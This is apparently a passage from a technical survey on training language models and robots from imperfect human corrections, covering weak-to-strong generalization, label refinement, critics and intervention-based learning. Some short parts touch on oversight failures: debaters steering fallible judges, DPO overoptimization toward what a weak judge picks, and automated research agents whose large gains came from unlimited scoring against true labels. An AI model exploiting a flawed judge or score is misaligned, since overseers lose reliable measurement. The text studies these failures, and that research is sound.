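The calculation changes if outputs are scarce. Suppose obtaining a new output takes s times as much effort as labeling it once. At a 20% error rate, labeling each output three times takes less total effort than labeling more outputs once when s exceeds about 1.7. At a 40% error rate, the threshold falls to about 0.7. For a language model's outputs, s is usually close to zero, but it may be large for rare medical cases or for bugs that take a day to reproduce.

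Research on labeling images supports the same conclusion. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) prove in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that labeling many examples once each is better than labeling fewer examples repeatedly if the workers' quality exceeds a threshold. Their experiments support this when unlabeled examples cost almost nothing.

Their method also extends Dawid and Skene's to data where each example has only one label. It compares each worker with a model trained on all the labels, instead of with other workers. This works only if the model hasn't learned the workers' mistakes.

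A team can also buy second labels selectively. *ActiveLab* (2023) uses an algorithm to choose whether the next label should go to a new example or one that already has labels. In simulations, its advantage over labeling only new examples grew with the annotators' error rate. In a test set, a team can label every output three times, because a wrong label there distorts every later measurement and a few hundred outputs are cheap to label.

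### Voting on text

Whole rewrites rarely match, so a team has to vote on something smaller, such as a single fact. Suppose three editors listen to a phone call and review the summary "The customer wants a refund by Tuesday." One changes the day to Thursday, another writes "Refund requested, deadline Thursday", and the third leaves the sentence alone. All three versions differ, but two say Thursday. The team can settle the day by majority vote and then use either version that says Thursday.

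For problems with a final answer, a program can extract and count the answers, ignoring the text that leads to them. For longer texts, the team can ask editors which sentences need changing, then have one person rewrite only those that at least two editors marked. Assembling a text from the most popular version of each sentence is risky. For example, if two editors of a program rename the same variable differently, the combined version may not run.

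Models can vote on individual tokens. *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (2026) checks whether most of several teacher models assign a token a higher probability than the student does. If they do, training follows a teacher from that majority and reinforces the token. Otherwise, it follows a teacher that makes the token less likely. People can't vote this way, but they could mark each sentence of an output "keep" or "change". This takes less effort than writing three full rewrites, and a team can count the marks the same way.

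## Training when correctors share the same mistakes

Majority votes and repeated labels remove mistakes that vary from one corrector to the next, but not mistakes that all the correctors make. Suppose a company's editors correct summaries of phone calls in which customers often ask for something "by next Friday". The editors all took the same training course, which wrongly taught them to write down the date of the coming Friday. If a customer calls on Wednesday the 4th, every editor writes the 6th, and the vote is unanimous.

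### Two explanations that fit every correction

Customers may mean the coming Friday, in which case the editors are right. Or they may mean the Friday of the following week, the 13th, in which case the editors are wrong every time. The corrections are the same in both cases, so they can't favor either explanation. In Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the data are

odds before × (chance of these corrections if customers mean the 6th)/(chance of these corrections if customers mean the 13th).

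The editors write the 6th whatever the customers mean, so the fraction is 1 and the odds never change, however many corrections the learner sees. A learner that always writes the 6th is right on all of these calls if customers mean the 6th, but wrong on all of them if they mean the other date. A learner that picks between the dates at random is wrong half the time in either case. No method that uses only the corrections can guarantee an error rate below 50% on these calls.

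Ordinary training teaches the model the editors' rule, because that rule fits the labels best. More data therefore makes the model more certain of the 6th. More rounds of DAgger add labels for new calls, but the editors apply the same rule to those.

Comparing several correctors' answers doesn't reveal what their errors have in common either, only how the errors differ, as Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. Each answer is the truth plus an error, so adding any number to the truth and subtracting it from every error leaves the answers unchanged. If three engineers estimate that a repair will take 10, 11 and 12 hours, the truth may be 11 hours with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or 20 hours with errors of −10, −9 and −8.

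This ambiguity can hide whether training on a corrector's labels is worthwhile. Li and Cai construct two possible truths and two supervisors whose answers are the same under both. If one truth holds, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels does worse than that supervisor, with a mean squared error of 4.25 compared with 3.25. If the other holds, the student does better, with an error of 8.25 compared with 11.25. Without some true answers, nobody can tell whether the student has improved on the supervisor.

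To choose among m supervisors, a team has to determine at most m − 1 unknown quantities. The number of true labels this takes depends on those quantities, not on the size of the student's representation. In the Friday example, calling a few customers back would be enough. The proof covers only students that respond linearly to their labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

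### How a model can do better than its labels

Some of the missing information may already be in the model. Pretraining covers far more text than any editor has read, so the model may already be able to do a task well when the corrections start. In that case, the corrections mainly show which task people want it to do.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI turned this idea into a standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on true answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on true answers to see how well it could do. The *performance gap recovered* is 0 if the larger model only matches the small one and 1 if it matches the copy trained on true answers. When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a GPT-2-level supervisor, it typically recovered about half of the gap.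 It recovered nearly 80% when an extra term in the loss rewarded confident predictions, including those that contradicted the labels. Results were much poorer when the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

The student does better than its labels because it learns the task more easily than it learns the small model's mistakes. Given unlimited labels, it would eventually learn the mistakes too and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much stronger than the supervisor. Its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but finding that moment requires true answers. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also concludes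 that too much training on weak labels does harm.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, which seems encouraging for people who correct strong models. But those mistakes came from small models, and Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier to imitate, because models trained on human text become very good at predicting what people will say. The editors' rule about Fridays is simple and the model has probably seen it many times, so it could learn the rule from a few dozen corrections, long before any sensible point to stop training.

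### Unreliable demonstrations and unreliable comparisons

Burns and colleagues studied classification, where the model picks one of two labels. Ye and colleagues studied models that write whole answers and learn from an unreliable supervisor in both stages of training. In three of their four settings, the supervisor was a 2-billion-parameter model. It taught one 7-billion-parameter student to solve the school math problems in GSM8K, another to follow instructions and refuse unsafe ones, and a 70-billion-parameter student to write database queries. In the fourth setting, a 7-billion-parameter model taught a 70-billion-parameter student to solve the GSM8K problems.

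The supervisor, a small model, first trained on true answers to half of the prompts, then wrote demonstrations for the other half. A second version of the same model learned to pick the better of two answers. The student trained with SFT on the demonstrations, then with DPO on the second version's choices between pairs of the student's own answers.

After SFT, the student did better than its supervisor in all four settings but clearly worse than the same model trained on true answers. DPO then added little or nothing to the student's accuracy, and in some cases reduced it. When Ye and colleagues replaced the small model's choices on the math problems with correct ones, DPO improved the student, even though the student had started from unreliable demonstrations.

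The outcome depended on β, which controls how close DPO keeps the student to its starting point. A low β worked well when the comparisons were correct, because the student was free to change. When the comparisons were unreliable, a low β led to *overoptimization*, in which the student gets better at producing answers that the small model would pick but worse at the task. A high β prevented this but also preserved the mistakes that the student had copied during SFT. Only a narrow range of values in between gave any improvement.

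Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead of adjusting the model:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write a new answer to every prompt in the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Where the supervisor prefers the new answer, put it in place of the demonstration. Replace at most 15% of the data per round, starting with the choices the supervisor is most confident about.
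5. Train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the updated data, and return to step 1.

The split in step 1 makes the model less likely to repeat a mistake it saw in training. Because step 5 starts afresh, the new model can differ greatly from the last one, whereas DPO has to keep the model close to a flawed starting point. A wrong comparison in step 3 can spoil one training example, but many other examples still teach the same skill.

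In all four settings, label refinement improved the student more than DPO did. The table shows accuracy on the math problems for the 7-billion-parameter student.

| Training after SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO with a loss for noisy preferences (cDPO) | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| DPO comparing new answers with the demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
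| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The second row shows the best of three noise-tolerant DPO variants. Ye and colleagues suggest that such losses help little here because their theoretical justification assumes preferences flip at random, whereas the small model's mistakes are systematic. The method in the third row uses the same kind of comparison as label refinement, so refinement's advantage seems to come from changing the data and retraining.

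The unreliable comparisons were still necessary. When Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations with the models' answers without asking the supervisor, accuracy fell on every task. They suspect a form of model collapse, in which models can get worse when they train on their own unfiltered output.

Label refinement corrects mistakes that people make when writing but notice when they see a better answer, so it can't remove a mistake that the supervisor also makes when comparing. For example, editors who believe that "next Friday" means the 6th will reject every summary that says the 13th. Suppose the new answer and the demonstration disagree in 500 cases. The new answer is right in 300 of them and the demonstration in 200, and the supervisor picks the right one 70% of the time. The dataset gains 210 right answers and loses 60. Now suppose that in 100 of the 300 cases, the demonstration contains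 an error that the supervisor believes to be correct. The supervisor keeps the demonstration in all 100, so the dataset gains only 140 right answers, and those 100 errors survive every later round.

Ye and colleagues also ran the comparison with people. Online workers wrote answers to 1,000 general instructions. They had one to two minutes for each answer and weren't allowed to look anything up. Workers also compared pairs of answers, at about 30 seconds a pair, for two rounds of each method. The student was the 70-billion-parameter model. Label refinement improved on the model trained on the workers' original answers, and it beat DPO again. This is the most direct evidence that the method works with human mistakes. But people in a hurry probably write many short or incomplete answers, which they can easily recognize as worse than a model's. The study doesn't show how the method handles mistakes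 that people would make even with plenty of time.

### Weak-to-strong training since 2025

Later work has mostly tried to identify which weak labels to trust. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a small network learns to predict whether a weak teacher's answer is right from the teacher's internal activations. The network trains on questions with known answers, then scores the teacher's labels on new sets of questions. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The weak teachers were models from the same families with 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, which had accuracies of 43.1% and 52.6%.

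| Labels for the student | OLMo2 13B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels on which two teachers agree | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Weak labels with the highest trust scores | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

Agreement between two teachers was a poor guide to which labels were right. For the Qwen student, it was slightly worse than choosing at random. Training with the trust scores worked nearly as well as training on true labels, because the scoring network had learned from true answers to similar questions. The network became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

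A team could try something similar with human editors, using the outputs it plants to measure error rates. It can't read an editor's internal activations, but it could train a model on the editors' corrections of those outputs to predict which corrections tend to be wrong, at least for the kinds of error it planted. The model could use clues such as the topic, the editor and the time spent.

There are theoretical reasons to doubt that refinement alone can remove shared errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) studies a different procedure from Ye and colleagues' method. A strong model receives weak answers as extra input and writes new labels. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the model has several possible interpretations of the task and uses the weak answers to infer which one applies. It usually leaves some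 probability on the wrong interpretations, so its new labels keep an error that more data does not remove. Training directly on the weak labels also leaves such an error. An idealized method that explicitly models the weak labels avoids the problem, but it may be impractical for real tasks.

The largest reported gains came from automated research. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), Anthropic had nine Claude agents look for better training methods. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. The agents reached 97% within five days. However, they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score based on the true labels, which a team with only flawed corrections doesn't have. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods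 on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which is within the noise.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) rewards a strong student for tokens that reinforcement learning made more likely in a smaller, weaker model, instead of training the student to copy that model's answers. The student learns the direction of the improvement, so it can benefit from a teacher weaker than itself. Preference training on human edits is similar because it uses the difference between the original and the edit. But if the edit reflects a mistake that correctors share, training on that difference moves the model in the wrong direction.

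### When the corrector knows something the model can't

Correct labels can also teach a model to make false statements. Suppose an editor has listened to the recording of a call, but the model sees only an agent's notes, which mention a refund but no deadline. The editor adds "by Thursday", which the customer did say, but the model can't work that out from the notes.

Suppose customers choose the five weekdays equally often. The policy that best fits the editor's corrections then gives each day a probability of 20%. The model names a day in every summary and is wrong 80% of the time, although every label it trained on was right. More data from the same editor would bring the model's probabilities closer to 20% but leave the error rate at 80%.

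Experiments on fine-tuning support this concern. According to *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), models struggle to learn new facts from fine-tuning, and as they learn them, they make more false statements about things they knew before. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a model's invented answers tend to resemble the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. A model trained to answer unfamiliar questions with confident factual claims tends to do the same on new ones, while a model trained to answer "I don't know" tends to give that answer instead.

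More recent evidence comes from self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student model that can also see the reference solution. *DAPD* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often students stated an answer without support and then reasoned as if it were already established. Averaged over five model sizes, these cases rose during training from 13 to 37 per 10,000 attempts, while accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell from 59.6% to 53.2%.

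To test whether the hidden solution was responsible, Wu and colleagues kept the same teacher but let the student see its own complete answer during training, so both had a full solution in view. Late in training, there were 45% fewer unsupported claims and accuracy was 6.2 points higher. The mismatch in information therefore seems to have substantially harmed the student's training. The unsupported claims can't explain most of the lost accuracy, because 24 extra claims per 10,000 attempts could lower it by only about a quarter of a point. They are probably the most visible sign of a wider change in how the student reasons.

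Competition results also need some caution. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, Robert and Qader (2026) point out that a test such as the AIME has only 30 questions, so one more right answer raises the score by over three points. Wu and colleagues averaged 12 attempts per question, which reduces sampling noise but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

Hidden information does harm when the student is trained on details it could only have copied. It can also help, as when a reference solution draws attention to a useful step that the student could have found from the problem alone. Correcting an arithmetic mistake in a summary is safe even if the editor used a calculator, but adding the day of the refund is not, because the student had no way to work it out.

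Putting the editor's source in the prompt solves this problem only if the model will also have the source when people use it. In one experiment in *DOPD* (2026), both teacher and student saw the hidden information during training. This removed the mismatch, but the student improved less than with ordinary distillation because it had only adapted to having the information. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) instead trains a copy of the model that sees the hidden information to succeed while staying close to what a copy without it would write. Human editors could do something similar by making the best correction that the model's input supports.

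| Source of the corrected fact | What to train on |
|---|---|
| The model's input | The correction as written |
| Something the model will have in use, such as a transcript of the call | The correction, with that source added to the prompt |
| Something the model will never have | A version that leaves the fact open, such as "The notes give no deadline" |

Editors can sort corrections into these rows by noting where each new fact came from. They will sometimes forget to do this, especially when a fact seems obvious. A second person who sees only the model's input can catch many of these omissions by marking every statement that the input doesn't support.

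### Correctors with other evidence

A team that wants to find shared mistakes has to check some corrections against evidence that its correctors didn't use. For the phone summaries, it could call customers back. If a shared mistake affects 1% of outputs, checking about 300 random outputs gives a 95% chance of finding it, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Once the team finds one case, it can search for similar ones and correct them together, which takes much less work than finding each one separately.

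Hiring correctors with different professional backgrounds should also help, although there is little direct evidence. In Minder and colleagues' translation study, researchers in the subject left fewer faults uncorrected than translators did, but the published counts don't show how many faults both groups missed. If the translators noticed most of the faults that the researchers missed, pairing a translator with a researcher would work far better than pairing two researchers. A team can check this by giving people from each background the same text with planted errors and counting the errors that both groups miss.

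Automatic tests can miss the same mistakes as human correctors because people write the tests. Claude's extra change to yamllint passed all the unit tests because nobody had written a test for it. If the test writer and the corrector share a misunderstanding, the incorrect code will pass. It is safer for someone other than the corrector to write the tests from the specification, without seeing the corrected code.

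### Model critics

A model critic points out possible faults in an output, and a person then decides what to change. Critics can find faults that people overlook. McAleese and colleagues (2024) showed this with ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. Reviewers in the study also preferred the model's criticism of code to human criticism in 63% of cases when the bugs had occurred naturally. The critic sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these and found about as many real bugs as the critic did alone.

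Other studies found smaller benefits. Highlights helped translators correct somewhat more errors in a study by Sarti and colleagues, but an AI review didn't help developers find more errors in a study by Tufano and colleagues. In the experiments on critique-guided distillation, up to 27% of the teacher's objections were invalid.

A critic's invalid objection can persuade an editor to change a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose that a model is right 95% of the time, and an unaided editor repairs half of its wrong answers and breaks 1% of its right ones. Editing then raises accuracy by 1.55 points. With a critic, the editor repairs 70% of the wrong answers but breaks 4% of the right ones. Editing now lowers accuracy by 0.3 points (0.05 × 70 − 0.95 × 4 = −0.3), even though the editor repairs more wrong answers. A team should therefore measure how often editors break right answers when they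 use the critic.

A critic can also share the correctors' mistakes. If it learned from ratings by people who read "next Friday" as the 6th, it will mark summaries that say the 13th as wrong. A critic based on the same model as the one it criticizes may miss the same faults. Wen and colleagues tuned four methods by hand, including critic training, in which a strong model learns to help a weak one judge answers. The best of the four recovered only 23% of the gap on chat preferences. The judge in that test was a model with half a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about human judges.

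To limit new errors, the team can require the critic to support each objection with evidence the editor can check, such as an input that makes the program fail or the moment in a recording when the customer names a date. The editor should also record a judgment before seeing the criticism and again afterward. Comparing the two shows how often the critic changed the editor's mind and whether the changes were improvements.

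### Debate with judges who are sometimes wrong

No test or callback exists for some outputs. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on loosely defined research tasks that are hard to supervise. One proposal for such tasks is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human judges them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the hope that training on the judge's decisions will reward honest arguments, even about work too complex for the judge to check unaided. A weakness of debate is that the judge may make systematic errors.

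Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute proposed a partial answer in 2025, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which. In the proposed debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may change the human's answers to at most a fraction ε of all questions. With unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win only if her argument survives whichever answers Bob changes. An argument that depends on one human judgment therefore fails if Bob can change that judgment, while an argument with several separate lines of support may survive.

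The fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions they are asked. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might steer the discussion toward strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. Correctors' error rate can also rise as the model improves, because the outputs that still need correcting may be the ones on which correctors are least reliable.

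Irving's post reports no experiments, and readers raised further problems in the comments. One asked how to measure ε for questions without known answers. A reply suggested giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and more time. Another reader noted that only a few human answers may be relevant to a given statement. If Bob knows the statement before choosing what to overwrite, he can change all of those answers while staying well within his limit, so Alice loses even when the statement is true.

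## Training a model to do better than its corrector

Imitation trains a model to match its corrector. To train it to do better, a team needs to know how well an action works out, as well as which action the corrector would choose. Some methods measure the outcome by finishing the task after each action. Others infer it from when people step in, or combine corrections with a separate reward.

### Trying an action and letting the corrector finish

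A learner with a low error rate can still make one disastrous decision, as in the race with the muddy track. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car on a cliff road. A learner that drives off the cliff at once still agrees with the driver at nearly every step, because after the car goes over the edge, the driver can only go straight on.

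Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), measures costs instead of counting disagreements:

1. Run the current policy and stop it at a random turn.
2. Try an action there, for instance a random one.
3. Let the corrector finish the task, and record the total cost from that point on, known as the *cost-to-go*.
4. Add the state, the action and its cost to the data from earlier rounds.
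5. Train the policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go, and return to step 1.

Suppose that at turn 30 of the yamllint case, the engineer would write a test script, while the agent would edit the code directly. The engineer finishes many copies of the attempt from that turn and fixes the bug in 50% of those that continue with the script and 70% of those that continue with the edit. DAgger trains the agent to write the script because that is what the engineer would do, while AggreVaTe trains it to make the edit because the engineer fixes the bug more often after the edit.

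The effect on the whole policy follows from the comparison behind DAgger's bound, in which the corrector takes over one turn earlier or later. Adding up the differences for all turns gives

learner's success rate − corrector's success rate = sum over turns of (success rate after the learner's action − success rate after the corrector's action).

The corrector finishes the task in both terms on the right, and the averages are over the states the learner reaches. If the learner's action is never worse than the corrector's by this measure, no difference is negative, so the learner does at least as well as the corrector overall. If the two differ only in situations like turn 30, and 30% of attempts reach such a situation once, the learner's success rate is 0.30 × 20 = 6 percentage points higher. Ross and Bagnell's bound guarantees only that the learner comes close to the corrector, but the identity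 in its proof allows the learner to do better.

This is one step of *policy improvement*. AggreVaTe measures how well each action turns out when the corrector takes over afterward, so it can find single actions that are better than the corrector's, but not a sequence of unusual actions that helps only if the learner completes it.

Wrong advice does less harm in AggreVaTe than in DAgger, because the completions show how well the advice works. But something still has to score the completions. If the editors who wrongly write the 6th for "next Friday" also judge the finished summaries, the model will learn to write the 6th.

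The measurements also take a long time. The engineer has to complete the task about 46 times after each action for a gap of 20 points to equal two standard errors. At 20 minutes per completion, one decision takes 31 hours. Sharing data across similar situations helps, but Ross and Bagnell acknowledge that AggreVaTe gets only one number from an attempt, while DAgger gets a label for every turn. They suggest imitating first, then using AggreVaTe to refine a policy that is already reasonable. The "AggreVaTe-style" variant that Li and colleagues tested on coding agents skips the measurement and copies the teacher's turns, so it trains the model only to match the teacher.

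Another problem is that the corrector may be able to finish what the learner can't. Ross and Bagnell imagine a choice between a short, narrow road along a cliff and a longer, safe one. An expert reaches the destination faster on the narrow road, so AggreVaTe sends the learner that way, and the learner eventually falls off. Similarly, an engineer might be able to finish an ambitious rewrite that the agent could never complete alone.

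The second algorithm, NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration), reverses the roles. It starts in states that a good policy, such as the corrector's, would reach, then tries an action and lets the learner finish. The costs therefore reflect the learner's own ability. The guarantee weakens quickly if the best policy available to the learner would visit different states.

### Mixing the corrector's completions with the learner's

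Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, combine both kinds of completion. Their algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), tries every available action in each state the learner reaches. After each of these actions, the teacher's policy chooses the remaining actions with probability β, and otherwise the learner's own policy does.

A learner that judges actions by a poor teacher's completions can miss a good option. In one of their examples, the teacher ends up with almost the same loss after either of two actions, so the learner picks the one with the slightly lower loss. The learner would have done far better after the other action, but it can discover this only from its own completions.

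The guarantee for LOLS limits a weighted sum of two quantities:

β × (learner's loss − teacher's loss) + (1 − β) × (gain still available from changing single decisions) ≤ Tδ,

where T is the number of decisions and δ measures how far the learner's choices fall short of the best ones. A policy is *locally optimal* if changing any one of its decisions would not improve it. Let β be 0.5 and Tδ be 0.02. If the learner only matches the teacher, single changes can gain at most 0.04 in total, so the learner is nearly locally optimal. If its loss is 0.3 lower than the teacher's, the available gain could be as large as 0.34. With a poor teacher, the theorem therefore promises near-local optimality or a large improvement on the teacher, but not necessarily both.

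However, the error δ is not guaranteed to shrink to zero, even with unlimited data and a learner that can represent any policy. Chang and colleagues also prove that reaching a local optimum can take on the order of 2^T updates for T decisions, or roughly a billion when T is 30.

LOLS did much better in practice than this worst case suggests. Chang and colleagues tested it on dependency parsing, the task of finding which other word each word in a sentence depends on. They used an optimal teacher, a mediocre one that made good moves only when they were obvious, and a bad one that made arbitrary moves. The table shows the percentage of words attached correctly. The mixture used β = 0.5.

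| Teacher | Teacher finishes | Mixture (LOLS) | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Mediocre | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

With the mixture, replacing the optimal teacher with a bad one lowered performance by only 1.1 points, compared with 14.9 points when the teacher always finished. Mixing can hurt when the teacher is good. On another task, part-of-speech tagging, it lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 94.1%. In all these tests, the training loss was computed from correct human annotations, which gave the learner a reliable score and let it overcome bad advice.

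### Treating an intervention as a penalty

Many teams have no such score. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gets one from the person's decision to step in, on the grounds that people often recognize a mistake more easily than they can fix it. A safety driver is right to slam on the brakes just before a collision, but the car should learn to avoid the situation rather than copy the braking.

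RLIF gives the step just before an intervention a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to act in ways that people rarely interrupt. The training data includes the human's actions and their results, but RLIF doesn't assume those actions are correct.

In the simulated tests, the corrector stepped in about 95% of the time when the learner's action was worse than the corrector's by more than some margin, and about 5% of the time otherwise. The tests compared the two actions using a separate value function, which estimates how well an attempt will go after each action, so a simulated corrector that acted badly could still judge actions well. The table shows results for the weakest correctors, on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert.

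| Task | Corrector | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robotic hand | about 10 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 28.3 |
| Walking | about 20 | 11.9 | 102.9 | 19.1 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25.2 | 108.0 | 75.1 |

The last column shows that RLIF depends on when interventions happen. When they came at random, most of the advantage disappeared in two of the three tasks. Results also got worse when Luo and colleagues timed interventions with a less accurate value function.

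RLIF's theory explains why. The learner falls short of the best possible policy by at most an error term plus the smaller of two shortfalls, that of the corrector's own actions and that of the policy implied by the corrector's judgment. For example, if the best policy succeeds 95% of the time, the corrector 50%, and a policy matching the corrector's judgment 85%, RLIF's bound is 10 points plus the error term, compared with 45 points for DAgger.

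With a human operator intervening, a robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters. It succeeded every time after six rounds, which took 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. These tests show that interventions by a real person can carry enough information for a robot to learn a task, at least when failure is easy to see.

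Failures in text are often hard to see. If reviewers object to 10% of correct but unusual answers and 5% of wrong answers that look plausible, RLIF will train a model to give the plausible wrong answers rather than the unusual correct ones. Minimizing edit distance has the same weakness.

### When people step in

RLIF also assumes that a bad action triggers the intervention. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. In 24 training runs with about 200,000 recorded steps, the robot's latest action was hardly any worse just before interventions than at other times. Instead, people intervened when the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps.

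An engineer who loses patience with the yamllint agent at turn 30 fits this pattern. RLIF would penalize turn 29, when the agent read the same file for the tenth time, although that was hardly worse than reading it for the ninth. Reinforcement learning can assign part of the penalty to earlier turns, but a team that labels text could simply ask the engineer when the agent went wrong.

The corrections people gave were also worse than their demonstrations. By the end of training, the robot often preferred different actions from the corrections in the same states, and its preferred actions had an equal or higher estimated value. Teegavarapu and colleagues think this is partly because a task can have several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, and the person can't see which one the robot is learning.

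Their method, Q-OIL, therefore uses corrections as suggestions for what to try. The robot learns from a task reward, plus a bonus for actions taken while the person is in control. If the bonus counted toward the value of earlier states, the robot would learn to get stuck to receive help. Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates. One includes the bonus for the current action only. The other estimates the value of everything that follows, without the bonus. As interventions become rarer, the bonus matters less and the robot learns mainly from the task reward. In simulation and on real robots, success rates were 10–50% higher than with competing methods.

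Teegavarapu and colleagues also built a simulated corrector that steps in when progress stalls. Six learning algorithms ranked in the same order with this corrector as with real users, while the ranking from a corrector that reacted to single bad actions matched less well. The test covered only six algorithms, and the researchers had tuned the simulation on human data. Still, results from simulated correctors may not carry over to people if the simulated corrections come at the wrong times.

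### Combining imperfect corrections with an imperfect reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) address the case where both the corrections and the reward are unreliable. They train on both, hoping that each is right where the other is wrong. Their reward is a *proxy reward*, a rough measure of what the designer wants. For a self-driving car, it might give points for speed and subtract points for crashes.

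Their method, ICoPro, repeats three phases. First, the learner acts, and a labeler looks at short stretches of its behavior and may replace one action in each. At most 1% of all actions receive a label. Second, the learner adjusts its value estimates Q so that each corrective action a′ beats every alternative a by a margin C. For each corrected state, it minimizes

max over a of [Q(a) + margin(a)] − Q(a′),

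where the margin is C for every action except a′, for which it is 0. Third, the learner trains on the proxy reward while the margin loss stops it from forgetting the corrections. In states without a label, the learner's own earlier choices serve as provisional labels, which keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro on Atari games with simulated labelers. The table shows scores in three of the games.

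| | Boxing | Seaquest | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labeler | 66.1 | 1,072 | 26,866 |
| Proxy reward only | 2.0 | 707 | 19,414 |
| Corrections only | 25.0 | 790 | 13,259 |
| Both (ICoPro) | 61.5 | 1,275 | 23,344 |

Combining the two signals clearly worked better than using either alone, but the learner surpassed the labeler in only one of the seven games in the main comparison. It mostly reached nearly the labeler's level with few labels. It was more successful at overcoming random errors. Its performance held up when fewer than 25% of the corrections were random, and at 50% it did much better than the labeler.

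The tests with people used fewer than 500 labels per task. In Seaquest, the proxy reward doesn't properly reward rescuing divers, so people used corrections to teach the agent to rescue them. An agent trained on both the proxy reward and the corrections rescued 3.2 divers per game, compared with 2.1 for an agent that only copied the corrections. On a simulated highway, a car trained on both signals crashed in 22% of drives, compared with 41% for a car that only copied the corrections.

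In ICoPro, labelers choose which actions to correct, so the method needs no assumption about when people intervene. It does assume that the two signals fail in different situations, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when this holds. For the phone summaries, a program that converts "next Friday" into the coming Friday's date would be useless as a second signal, because it would make the same mistake as the editors.

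### Robots that learn from corrections and outcomes

Robotics companies now use both signals with large models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence. Robots attempt a task, sometimes with a person stepping in, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. A value function learns to predict how many steps remain until success. An action is labeled positive if it brings the robot closer to success than predicted, by more than a set threshold, and negative otherwise. The policy trains on all the actions, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input. In use, the policy receives the positive label, which prompts it to choose actions like those labeled positive in training.

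Training on the robot's own attempts more than doubled its successes per hour and roughly halved its failure rate at folding varied laundry and making espresso. For assembling boxes, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without human help and 360 with it. Successes per hour doubled after the second round.

RECAP labels every human correction "positive", whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but add that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. A bad correction, unlike a bad action by the robot, is therefore labeled "positive" in training.

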